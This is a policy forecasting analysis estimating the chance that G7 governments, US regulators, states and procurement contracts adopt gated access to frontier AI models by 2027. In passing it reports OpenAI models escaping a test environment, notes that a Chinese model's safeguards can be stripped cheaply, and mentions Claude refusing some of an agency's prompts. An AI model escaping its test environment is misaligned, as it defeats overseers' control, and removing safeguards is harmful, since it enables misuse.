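Two or three adoptions are too few to determine the three unknowns in an adoption curve. Suppose one state has a policy at the start, two have it after two years and four after four years. A curve that levels off at 10 states fits those counts after rounding, and so does one that levels off at 50. The first curve gives about 9 adopters after ten years and 10 after twenty, while the second gives about 21 and 48. The early counts therefore contain almost no information about how many states will eventually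 adopt the policy.

In their forecasts, Connor and Clauset fixed the ceiling at 50 states, fitted the curve to the first five or ten adopters, and repeated the fit many times with small random changes to the dates. For same-sex marriage, the forecast from five states put 39% of the probability within two years of 2015, when the Supreme Court made it legal nationwide. For laws restricting the ingredients of methamphetamine, the equivalent share was also 39% with five states, but it fell to 26% with ten, because 15 more states then acted within a single year. Both policies were already known to have become national, so the tests could only assess forecasts of when a policy becomes national, not whether it does.

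The same method gave 2023 as the median year for national legalisation of recreational marijuana, which didn't happen that year, but one missed median is weak evidence against the method. "Stand your ground" laws, which widen the right to use force in self-defence, show more about its limits. One state passed such a law in 1994, no other did until 2005, and then many followed at once. Some of the curves fitted to the first five adopters put national action after 2050. A curve fitted to California's breach notification law at the end of 2004, just before many other states passed their own, would have been similarly useless.

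An adoption curve for the G7 could be fitted to at most six followers. For a group this small, a hazard rate estimated from similar cases is more dependable.

### A starting probability for the G7 question

This forecast is about whether at least two of six governments will adopt gated access between 7 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, a period of about 1.07 years. Excluding Huawei from 5G networks is a reasonable first reference class because governments were restricting a powerful foreign technology, often under powers they already had, and because the exclusions spread more slowly than one of the other two cases, the TikTok device bans and the pathogen laws, and faster than the other. All figures calculated here from the adoption dates are estimates.

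Counting in years from Australia's decision in August 2018, Japan was at risk for one year, the United States, Britain and France for two each, and Germany for six. Canada and Italy never adopted a general binding measure in those six years, so they contribute six each. That makes five adoptions in 25 government-years, a hazard of 20%. One government's chance of adopting in 1.07 years is then 1 − 0.8^1.07, or 21%. If the six governments decided independently, the chance that at least two adopt would be:

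> 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one) = 1 − 0.24 − 0.39 = 0.37

The 37% estimate depends on small decisions. Counting the ban Canada announced in 2022 gives six adoptions in 23 government-years, which raises the hazard to 26% and the probability to 53%. The hazard also was not constant, since four of the five adoptions in the original count came in the first two years. The choice of reference class affects the estimate more than either of these issues.

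| Reference class | Adoptions ÷ years at risk | Yearly hazard | At least two of six, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state laws in recent decades | – | 5% | 4% |
| Pathogens for vetted laboratories | 4 ÷ 59 | 7% | 6% |
| Huawei in 5G, hazard halved | – | 10% | 13% |
| Huawei in 5G | 5 ÷ 25 | 20% | 37% |
| TikTok on government devices, first year | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% | 91% |

Since the question needs two adoptions, errors in the hazard are magnified. Halving it cuts the answer by about two thirds.

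The Huawei restrictions are a well-known case of spread, so their adoption rate should be halved, as suggested earlier for such cases. The United States also pressured its allies over Huawei, and no similar pressure is known for AI gates, which is another reason to start from 10%.

There is also a little direct evidence. In the six months since the American directive of June 2026, none of the other six governments has clearly adopted a gate, which makes no adoptions in about three government-years. Taken alone, those figures give a hazard of zero, and one adoption would have given 33%. Neither is believable. A simple prior avoids such jumps by treating the reference class as if it were data already seen:

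> hazard = (a + new adoptions) ÷ (b + new government-years)

Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 10 gives a prior hazard of 10% with a deliberately light weight of ten government-years. The estimate is now 1 ÷ 13, or 7.7%. One adoption in the same period would have made it 2 ÷ 13, or 15%. A forecaster more confident in the reference class could set *a* to 5 and *b* to 50, which gives 9.4%. At a hazard of 7.7%, each government has about an 8% chance of adopting by the deadline. If governments decide independently, the chance that at least two adopt is also about 8%.

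### When adoptions influence one another

The independence assumption is certainly wrong. Mallinson and Jansa point out that ordinary event history models also treat rows as independent and rely on predictors such as neighbours' adoptions to capture any influence between governments. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator*, by Harden, Desmarais and colleagues, builds the links between governments into the model, but this again requires data on many policies.

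A rough calculation adapted from the earlier example of a hacking incident is enough for six governments. The chance of an incident before the deadline is again one in five, and if it happens, each government again has a 30% chance of adopting. Without an incident, that chance is now 2.7%. Each government's overall chance is still about 8%, but the outcomes are distributed differently.

| Governments that adopt | If independent | With a possible shared shock |
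|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% |
| Exactly one | 32% | 17% |
| Two or more | 8% | 12% |

Allowing for a possible shock makes both no adoptions and clusters of adoptions more likely, and a single adoption less likely. Multiplying the separate chances is most inaccurate for large clusters. If six adoptions each have an 8% chance, multiplying gives about a one in three million chance that all six happen. With the possible shock, the chance is about one in 7,000, roughly 500 times as likely.

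Direct influence has a similar effect. If the first adoption immediately doubled the hazard of the other five, the chance of at least two would be 14%. Competition for business could have the opposite effect. DellaVigna and Kim simulate influence. They start a hypothetical policy in California, draw at random which states adopt each year, recalculate each remaining state's chance of adopting from the new list of adopters, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times. A forecaster can do the same for six governments in a spreadsheet.

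A reasonable starting probability that at least two of the six governments adopt gated access is therefore about 12%. It would be nearer 7% if France, Germany and Italy acted only through the EU, because the question counts an EU measure once, which would reduce the six governments to four. Without halving the Huawei rate, the starting probability would be 37%, even before allowing for a shared shock. All these figures include agreements that stay secret, so a forecaster still has to lower them to account for that possibility.

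## Other US regulators and the states

The starting estimate of about 12% is for foreign governments, each of which decides for itself. US regulators decide less separately, because the president can instruct some of them, Congress can bind all of them, and three of the seven agencies in the question on US regulators usually write their rules together. A forecaster therefore has to work out how many separate decisions are involved before counting how many agencies might adopt a gate.

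### Orders from above and influence between equals

When ten agencies comply with a presidential order, they are carrying out one decision. The Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are all in this chain of command. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the energy and nuclear regulators have boards whose members serve fixed terms and vote on rules. One of these boards adopting a gate because another board's gate worked would count as diffusion.

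The distinction between executive and independent agencies has weakened. In February 2025 Trump ordered most independent agencies to send significant rules to the White House for review. The order covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its monetary policy. The White House can therefore obstruct gated access at an independent regulator more easily than it can impose it, since the regulator's board still has to vote for it.

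The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took 36 days to follow an executive order on AI terminology. On 29 September 2026 the order told federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of AI that uses the new term throughout, cites the order and repeats the order's support for AI adoption. This is clearly a case of following an instruction rather than learning.

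State bank supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, had already published their own guide to inspecting AI in mid-September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That guide also gives examiners risk tiers. The OCC may have borrowed the idea, or both may have been responding to the same problem, and the dates alone don't show which.

If a presidential order has a 10% chance of being issued and would bring in five agencies, the chance that all five adopt is about 10%. But outsiders can learn little from an order. Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June order on frontier models rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes its reasons and answers objections. An independent board that wanted to copy the June gates would have to write its own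 reasons.

### Bank supervisors after Mythos

Bank supervisors reacted immediately to Claude Mythos Preview because a model that finds flaws in software can find them in payment systems. On 7–8 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met privately with the heads of major banks, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026). A week later, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey warned that Mythos could "crack the whole cyber risk world open".

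The supervisors' first practical step came in May, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). In July the two agencies and the FDIC addressed their own security. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes procedures such as reading banks' most sensitive documents on site instead of moving them onto agency systems. The Federal Reserve (2026) added that the agencies would normally notify a bank within 72 hours of discovering a material breach involving the bank's confidential information.

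None of this restricts who may use a frontier model. The supervisors wanted banks to find their own weaknesses before criminals did, which required access to the strongest tools. Gating banks' access would work against that goal, unless supervisors came to fear misuse by a bank's staff or theft of its accounts.

On AI in general, the bank agencies have reached written guidance, the second rung of the adoption ladder. In May the three agencies were planning to ask the public about AI and model risk, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC's November framework lists sixteen areas for examiners to consider, including permitted uses, cybersecurity and suppliers, but it sets no supervisory expectations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out.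 Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use their existing tools without new rules. If supervisors agree, a formal rule is less likely.

The framework also assesses risk differently from the White House's June order, which starts from the model's capabilities. Under the framework, examiners are to consider what would happen if a system failed and how freely it can act. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A supervisor who followed this logic would restrict payment agents built on any model before considering who may use the newest one.

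The agencies have the power to order a bank to stop unsafe or unsound practices. The Bank Service Company Act, which the OCC (2026) cites in its cybersecurity report, also lets them examine some of the outside services that banks buy. According to the same report, banks in the OCC's system hold $16.7 trillion, or 67% of all US bank assets, so a single OCC rule could limit most of the industry, by assets, to using Mythos through vetted staff accounts.

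Time is the bigger obstacle. In December 2020 the three agencies proposed a modest rule requiring banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours, and it took effect more than fifteen months later, in April 2022. At that pace, a gating rule proposed in January 2027 would take effect in spring 2028, after the forecast closes. Supervisors can instruct a single bank much faster, but they usually do so confidentially, and only a published rule or order counts toward the question.

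A theft or outage at a bank that investigators trace to a frontier model could speed them up, and so could Bessent. He does not oversee AI testing, but he was the contact when Amazon raised its concerns about Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), and his worries about the financial sector helped reopen talks between the White House and Anthropic. The OCC is part of his department, although by law he cannot block its rules.

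### Securities, health, energy and nuclear regulators

Other agencies already check people or systems before allowing something dangerous, so gating access to frontier models would extend an existing practice. The table lists the powers they could use, and its last column is a judgment.

| Regulator | Power it could use | Closest thing to a gate it already runs | What would most likely move it |
|---|---|---|---|
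| SEC | Rules for exchanges, clearing houses and brokers | Exchanges and clearing houses must test and secure their systems | An attack on a market, or a joint effort with bank agencies |
| FDA | Approval of medicines and medical devices | Registries for some high-risk medicines | A medical product built on a frontier model |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Registration of laboratories that hold listed pathogens | FBI checks on the people who handle them | A biological incident involving AI |
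| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Approval of mandatory reliability standards for the grid | Background checks on people with access to important grid systems | An attack on the grid |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Plant licences and orders to their holders | Background checks and cybersecurity plans | An attack, or a specific threat to plants |

An industry body drafts the grid's standards, and FERC approves them or sends them back. FERC ordered a supplier security standard in 2016 and approved it in 2018, and the standard took effect in 2020. That process took about four years, and a frontier-model standard begun in 2027 would be unlikely to take effect three years faster.

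The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent security orders to every commercial nuclear plant in February 2002, five months after the attacks of 11 September, but did not finish its permanent cybersecurity rule until 2009. After a shock, it could act before the end of 2027. However, it has less reason to act than a bank supervisor because plants isolate their most important digital systems from the internet, so a cloud-based model cannot ordinarily reach them.

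The SEC has been moving away from technology rules. In June 2025 it withdrew fourteen proposals, including ones on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software and on advisers' cybersecurity. To adopt a gate, it would have to reverse direction and then go through notice and comment.

A general-purpose model is not a medical device unless somebody sells it for a medical purpose, so the FDA can regulate a medical product built on the model but not the model itself. If the FDA cleared a diagnostic tool on condition that its underlying frontier model ran with a particular filter, a literal reader could count the filter as a named safeguard and resolve the question Yes, even though nobody intended that result. The question's author should exclude conditions that apply only to one medical product.

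The laboratory rules on pathogens control organisms and toxins, so they do not cover a model that explains how to work with them. Health officials could more easily act through research grants, by requiring funded scientists to use the strongest biology capabilities only through vetted accounts. The 2024 framework on synthetic DNA similarly told funded scientists which suppliers to use. Grant terms need no new statute, but they would not count towards the question on US regulators, because the agencies that award the grants are not on its list.

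### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and must notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer that has published its report can release the model to anyone.

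The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text, including this ban, with language modelled on California's law. The signed act keeps a 72-hour reporting deadline, which is shorter than California's. It also adds an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect in January 2027. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that contained a comparable ban.

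These two lost clauses are the closest any state has come to a release gate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern more widely. The strictest versions failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law. A third measure, Illinois's SB 315, passed the legislature in spring 2026 and is also about transparency. None of the three measures requires gated access.

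Hochul presented New York's law as building on California's, which is direct evidence of influence. Emulation and competition could both explain the copying, since a shared standard also spares developers the cost of complying with two. Copying California made New York's law weaker. Counting state AI laws as steps towards gating would therefore be a mistake, because in New York the policy now spreading among the states replaced one that was closer to gating.

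California's law is spreading to other states at an ordinary speed. If Illinois counts from the date its legislature acted, two of the other 49 states followed California in about 57 state-years, a rate of roughly 3.5% per state per year. DellaVigna and Kim found rates of 3% to 5% a year for laws that eventually spread.

New York's Department of Financial Services matters most among state regulators for this forecast, because it will oversee frontier developers under the RAISE Act and already supervises banks and insurers. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires those firms to limit who can access their systems. Insurance commissioners drew on that regulation for a model law that many states then adopted. The department's October 2024 advice on AI-related cyber risks created no new requirements. The department could turn such advice into a user gate by amending the 2017 regulation, without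 new legislation.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the order created a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 2026, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states on the list. The order also sought a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave states free to protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

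An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; only the courts or Congress can. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and the Illinois legislature acted the following spring, so the order did not visibly stop the spread. It may still have led legislators to quietly drop other bills.

A statute would have much more effect. In Shipan and Volden's study of smoking rules, a state prohibition cut a city's odds of adopting its own rule by 94%. If a congressional override has an estimated 15% chance of passing and would take effect halfway through the forecast period, the possibility of it lowers the expected number of state adoptions by only about 7% (0.15 × 0.5 × 0.94).

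The first serious proposal for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, was the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its preemption clause could reach all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law. OpenAI wanted a similar exchange, the "reverse federalism" set out in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), in which Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then bar the states from regulating the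 field.

That exchange points toward less gating by states. Developers would get one national disclosure standard, and states might be unable to revive the clause New York abandoned. But legislators who expected an override could also rush to pass laws first, as localities in North Carolina did before the state banned local smoking rules.

### Two bills that would put restrictions into law

Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with three sponsors from each party. The bill sorts developers by size, based on spending as well as revenue, so it can cover a laboratory that spends billions before it has much revenue. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), large developers would publish frameworks and undergo yearly audits, and the very largest would also have to hire a licensed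 outside verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

The bill borrows heavily from California, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the published framework and the definition of catastrophe as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but its emergency power is new.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. It would require the largest AI companies to be able to throttle their systems, shut them down or cut off users. The table compares the emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

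| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Trigger | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | A finding that an incident has occurred, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control |
| Possible order | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Stop the system, cut off users, suspend accounts or shut it down |
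| Time limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable on a new finding | None |
| Challenge | Expedited hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then the courts | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours, then the courts |
| Highest daily penalty | $10 million | $20 million |

Under both bills, developers could release models without waiting for approval, so neither creates a standing gate. An order under the FRONTIER Act would act as a release gate for the model it covered, since the secretary would have to list the conditions for lifting it. The June directive against Fable 5 would have been hard to justify under the Act. The reported problem was help with hacking, and under the Act, help with a cyber weapon is a catastrophic risk only if it is not otherwise publicly available. Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same thing.

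The Kill Switch Act would let officials flag a dangerous user for suspension, but everyone else would keep access without a check, so it would create a block list rather than a user gate. Its sponsors describe a broader power than the text gives. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but officials could issue an order under the bill only after an incident had happened outside structured testing. In an interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu later cited the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment as a reason to pass the bill in 2026. Lawyers could argue over whether that escape qualifies as such an incident, because it began in a test.

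Both bills have stalled. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the bill's referral to two committees. A week later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that nothing would move. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave Trump's opposition to regulation as one reason for the lack of progress.

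Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think this could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, stresses that any bill must still survive a veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). A deal is possible because the White House wants federal law to override state laws and many Democrats want limits on what the president can do to a developer, and the FRONTIER Act offers both.

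Passage of the FRONTIER Act would not resolve the question on US regulators as Yes, because neither Commerce nor Homeland Security is among the seven agencies. It could even make a Yes less likely, because federal bodies could then restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's orders. The act would leave states free to regulate companies that use AI, so New York could still tell its banks to vet their users.

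### Which agencies are likeliest to follow, and when

Bank supervisors have the strongest reason to gate access to frontier AI and the most readily available powers to do it. The estimated chance that they adopt a published gate is about 5%, and it depends mostly on whether a serious incident occurs. It assumes a 20% chance of such an incident before the end of 2027, a 20% chance that they would respond with a published gate, and a 1% chance that they would adopt one without an incident. The estimates for the other agencies are rougher because they are based on the agencies' powers and how quickly they have acted in the past.

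| Body | Estimated chance of a binding gate in force by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|
| Bank agencies (Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC together) | 5% |
| FDA | 2% |
| SEC | 1% |
| NRC | 1% |
| FERC | Under 1% |
| At least one of the seven agencies | 8% |
| At least one state, for developers or for firms it supervises | 6% |
| A new federal statute with emergency power over frontier models | 10% |

The 8% is slightly below what the separate figures would give if they were independent, because one incident could prompt several agencies to act. Guidance is much more likely than a rule, with perhaps a one-in-four chance by the end of 2027 that a bank agency will have published advice in favour of limiting the strongest hacking models to vetted users. Without an incident, a binding bank rule is unlikely before the second half of 2028, and grid or securities rules would probably take until 2029 or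 later. After a serious attack on a bank, the first orders could come within weeks.

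## Procurement rules and insurance contracts

A buyer or an insurer can gate access to a frontier model through a contract, while a regulator usually needs a published rule. A government department can refuse to hire a company that lets unvetted staff use the models most capable of hacking, and an insurer can refuse to cover it. The company may reject the terms, but a firm that depends on government work, or whose customers require it to carry insurance, will usually sign.

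### From a White House memo to a subcontractor

A condition on federal purchases often starts as a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) telling agencies what to buy and on what terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs catalogue contracts that other agencies order from, or the Department of War then turns the memo into a standard clause. Contracting officers put the clause into their contracts, and the contractor often has to copy it into its subcontracts. Lawyers call this a flow-down.

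If a procurement clause let contractors use models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber only through accounts the developer had vetted, a shipbuilder that signed it would have to impose the same term on the software firm that tests its control systems. This would happen without a vote in Congress. A contractor that breaks such a clause can lose the contract, and one that falsely claims to comply can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers.

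FedRAMP, which OMB created in December 2011, is a gate of this kind for cloud services. A provider documents its security controls, an independent assessor tests them, and an agency authorises the service. Other agencies can then rely on the same documents and test results. Agencies had to use the programme for cloud services that hold federal data, but GAO reported in 2019 that 15 of 24 major agencies did not always do so. Even so, authorisations at the 24 agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in two years.

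The states took about a decade to follow. StateRAMP (now GovRAMP), a non-profit that runs a similar scheme for state and local governments, launched in 2021. Texas passed a law that year requiring its agencies to use certified cloud services, and began applying it in January 2022. Texas accepts a FedRAMP authorisation in place of its own review, so providers that already sold to the federal government had little extra to do and little reason to object.

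The Pentagon issued cybersecurity rules for its suppliers faster than the suppliers put them into practice. A first clause, in November 2013, required contractors to protect sensitive technical data. In August 2015, weeks after the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people, the Pentagon widened the clause through an interim rule that took effect immediately. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to adopt 110 security controls written by NIST, and they had to include the clause in their contracts with subcontractors that handled the same data. But contractors attested to their own compliance, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not applying the controls consistently.

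In January 2020 the department published a certification scheme to check them, and it redesigned the scheme in 2021. Certification requirements under the new design did not start to enter contracts until November 2025, and the schedule left most outside assessments until a year after that.

A department can put a clause into new contracts almost immediately after a shock, but proving that suppliers comply can take a decade. The procurement question depends only on whether a standard clause is in force by the end of 2027, so the 2015 interim rule is a better guide than the certification scheme.

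### The AI clauses of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OMB's memorandum M-25-22 told agencies to prefer American AI and to stop vendors from training on the government's non-public data without permission. Eleven months later, GSA released a draft clause that cites the memo, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contracting officers would have had to insert it in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities, and GSA could have added it to existing catalogue contracts. The law firm Fox Rothschild's guide, *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), lists six core obligations, beginning with a duty to disclose any AI system used to perform the contract.

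Vendors asked for more time, and on 19 March GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and took the clause out of that spring's update of its catalogue contracts, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The draft did not refer to vendors' standard commercial terms, which these contracts normally include.

GSA published a narrower version of the clause on 17 June, limited to government data that large language models process. It dropped a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and added protections such as written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The flow-down requirements stayed broad and must reach developers, operators and integrators that may not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare,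 *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026). On 20 July, Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins still described the clause as a proposal in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

If GSA finishes the rule, OpenAI or Anthropic could take on duties to the government even when an agency uses their models through a reseller. A procurement gate would need to bind developers in the same way. The June clause protects the government's data and does not restrict who may use a model, but someone reading literally could call its data rules "named safeguards". The procurement question should therefore exclude terms that only protect the buyer's information, as FedRAMP's do, and count terms meant to limit what a model could help someone do or to keep unauthorized people from obtaining the model itself.

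The Department of War may come closer to writing such a term. The defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025 requires it to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys and to add that framework to its contract rules. A clause that barred contractors from using a frontier model until the developer had protected it against theft would be such a term. The department's record with supplier certification suggests that this will take until 2028 or later, unless it uses an interim rule again.

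### A buyer that wanted fewer safeguards

Government buyers also use contracts to remove restrictions. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its limits on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

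After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Letters dated 3 March designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first such designation of an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The government shut out a supplier because the supplier insisted on keeping a safeguard, so this was not a case of gated access. The episode still shows how quickly agencies can act, since they began to comply with an instruction that had not been written into a contract clause or opened for public comment.

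The court record also contains an example of why agencies dislike gates on their own access. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work. An agency in that position wants vetted access to a less restricted model, and has much less reason to object to a gate on its contractors.

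Hegseth had relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, held that the designation under the first statute was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers by forbidding contractors to deal with the company on unrelated work. The department remained free to choose another vendor. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, a supply-chain security act of 2018. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

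The appeals judges split over whether a "supply chain risk" requires bad intent. The majority held that the act covers what a company does, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as aimed at deliberate subversion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, presents the ruling as a threat to ordinary, openly stated licence terms. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern follows directly from the majority's reading.

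If motive is irrelevant, as this reading implies, a government that wanted more safeguards could also designate a model that had broken out of its test environment and lift the designation once the developer had fixed it. That would create a release gate for the defence market, though no official is known to have proposed it. The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Appeals courts reject nearly all such petitions, so three reversals are weak evidence without a count of the petitions this court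 rejected.

The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. Developers that want defence business now have a reason to keep usage limits out of their contracts, so gated access is unlikely to enter procurement through vendors.

### Barring Chinese models from contract work

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

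Such a ban would depend on a model's origin and would not count towards the procurement question, which covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It still matters for gated access, because buyers can forbid their contractors to use open-weight models, which developers cannot gate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) relays an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu builds complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. A contractor that failed the vetting for an American model could switch to Zhipu's, so a clause that gated only American models would be easy to evade.

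The chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, a case that shows how long procurement restrictions can take. The House intelligence committee warned about the two companies in 2012. Congress passed a law in 2018, and its ban on agencies hiring contractors who use the equipment took effect in August 2020, nearly eight years after the warning.

Restrictions on Chinese AI are moving faster. The House's China committee proposed prohibitions for agencies and contractors in 2025, Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported. Members of both parties then introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would bar agencies from using Chinese models without special approval, according to MeriTalk. The December 2025 defence act required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models out of its systems and contracts. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas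 Republican, has since called for a ban covering all agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.

A wider ban would be hard to enforce. The chairmen found that much of the use is difficult to track because a company can download a model, adapt it and rename it inside another product. They therefore also recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models in a product. A buyer would need something similar to enforce a user gate on subcontractors.

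### Purchasing rules in Britain and the EU

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could not have taken the same form in Europe. EU procurement law lists the grounds on which an authority may exclude a bidder, and a bidder can challenge the decision in court. A 2009 directive gives defence buyers more discretion, letting them reject a supplier they consider unreliable on security grounds, even on secret evidence. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, allows ministers to put a supplier on a debarment list for reasons of national security.

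These powers exclude suppliers but do not gate the use of a model. The guidance on AI is softer. Since March 2024, British guidance has encouraged departments to ask bidders whether they use AI, and the EU's model clauses for buying AI are voluntary templates.

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate is a closer match. It covers basic protections such as software updates and control over who can log in. The government launched it in June 2014 and by October required it of suppliers that handled certain sensitive or personal information. Ministers could add a rule about vetted AI accounts without an Act of Parliament, and it would count towards the G7 question because it would bind companies outside government. Small British firms that certify their whole organisation also receive cyber insurance with the certificate.

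### How likely a procurement gate is

The GSA clause has a fair chance of taking effect, but without a gated-access requirement. The table gives estimates for 31 December 2027.

| Outcome | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| GSA's data clause, or a successor, is in force | 60% |
| A rule bars Chinese models from contract work across the federal government | 30% |
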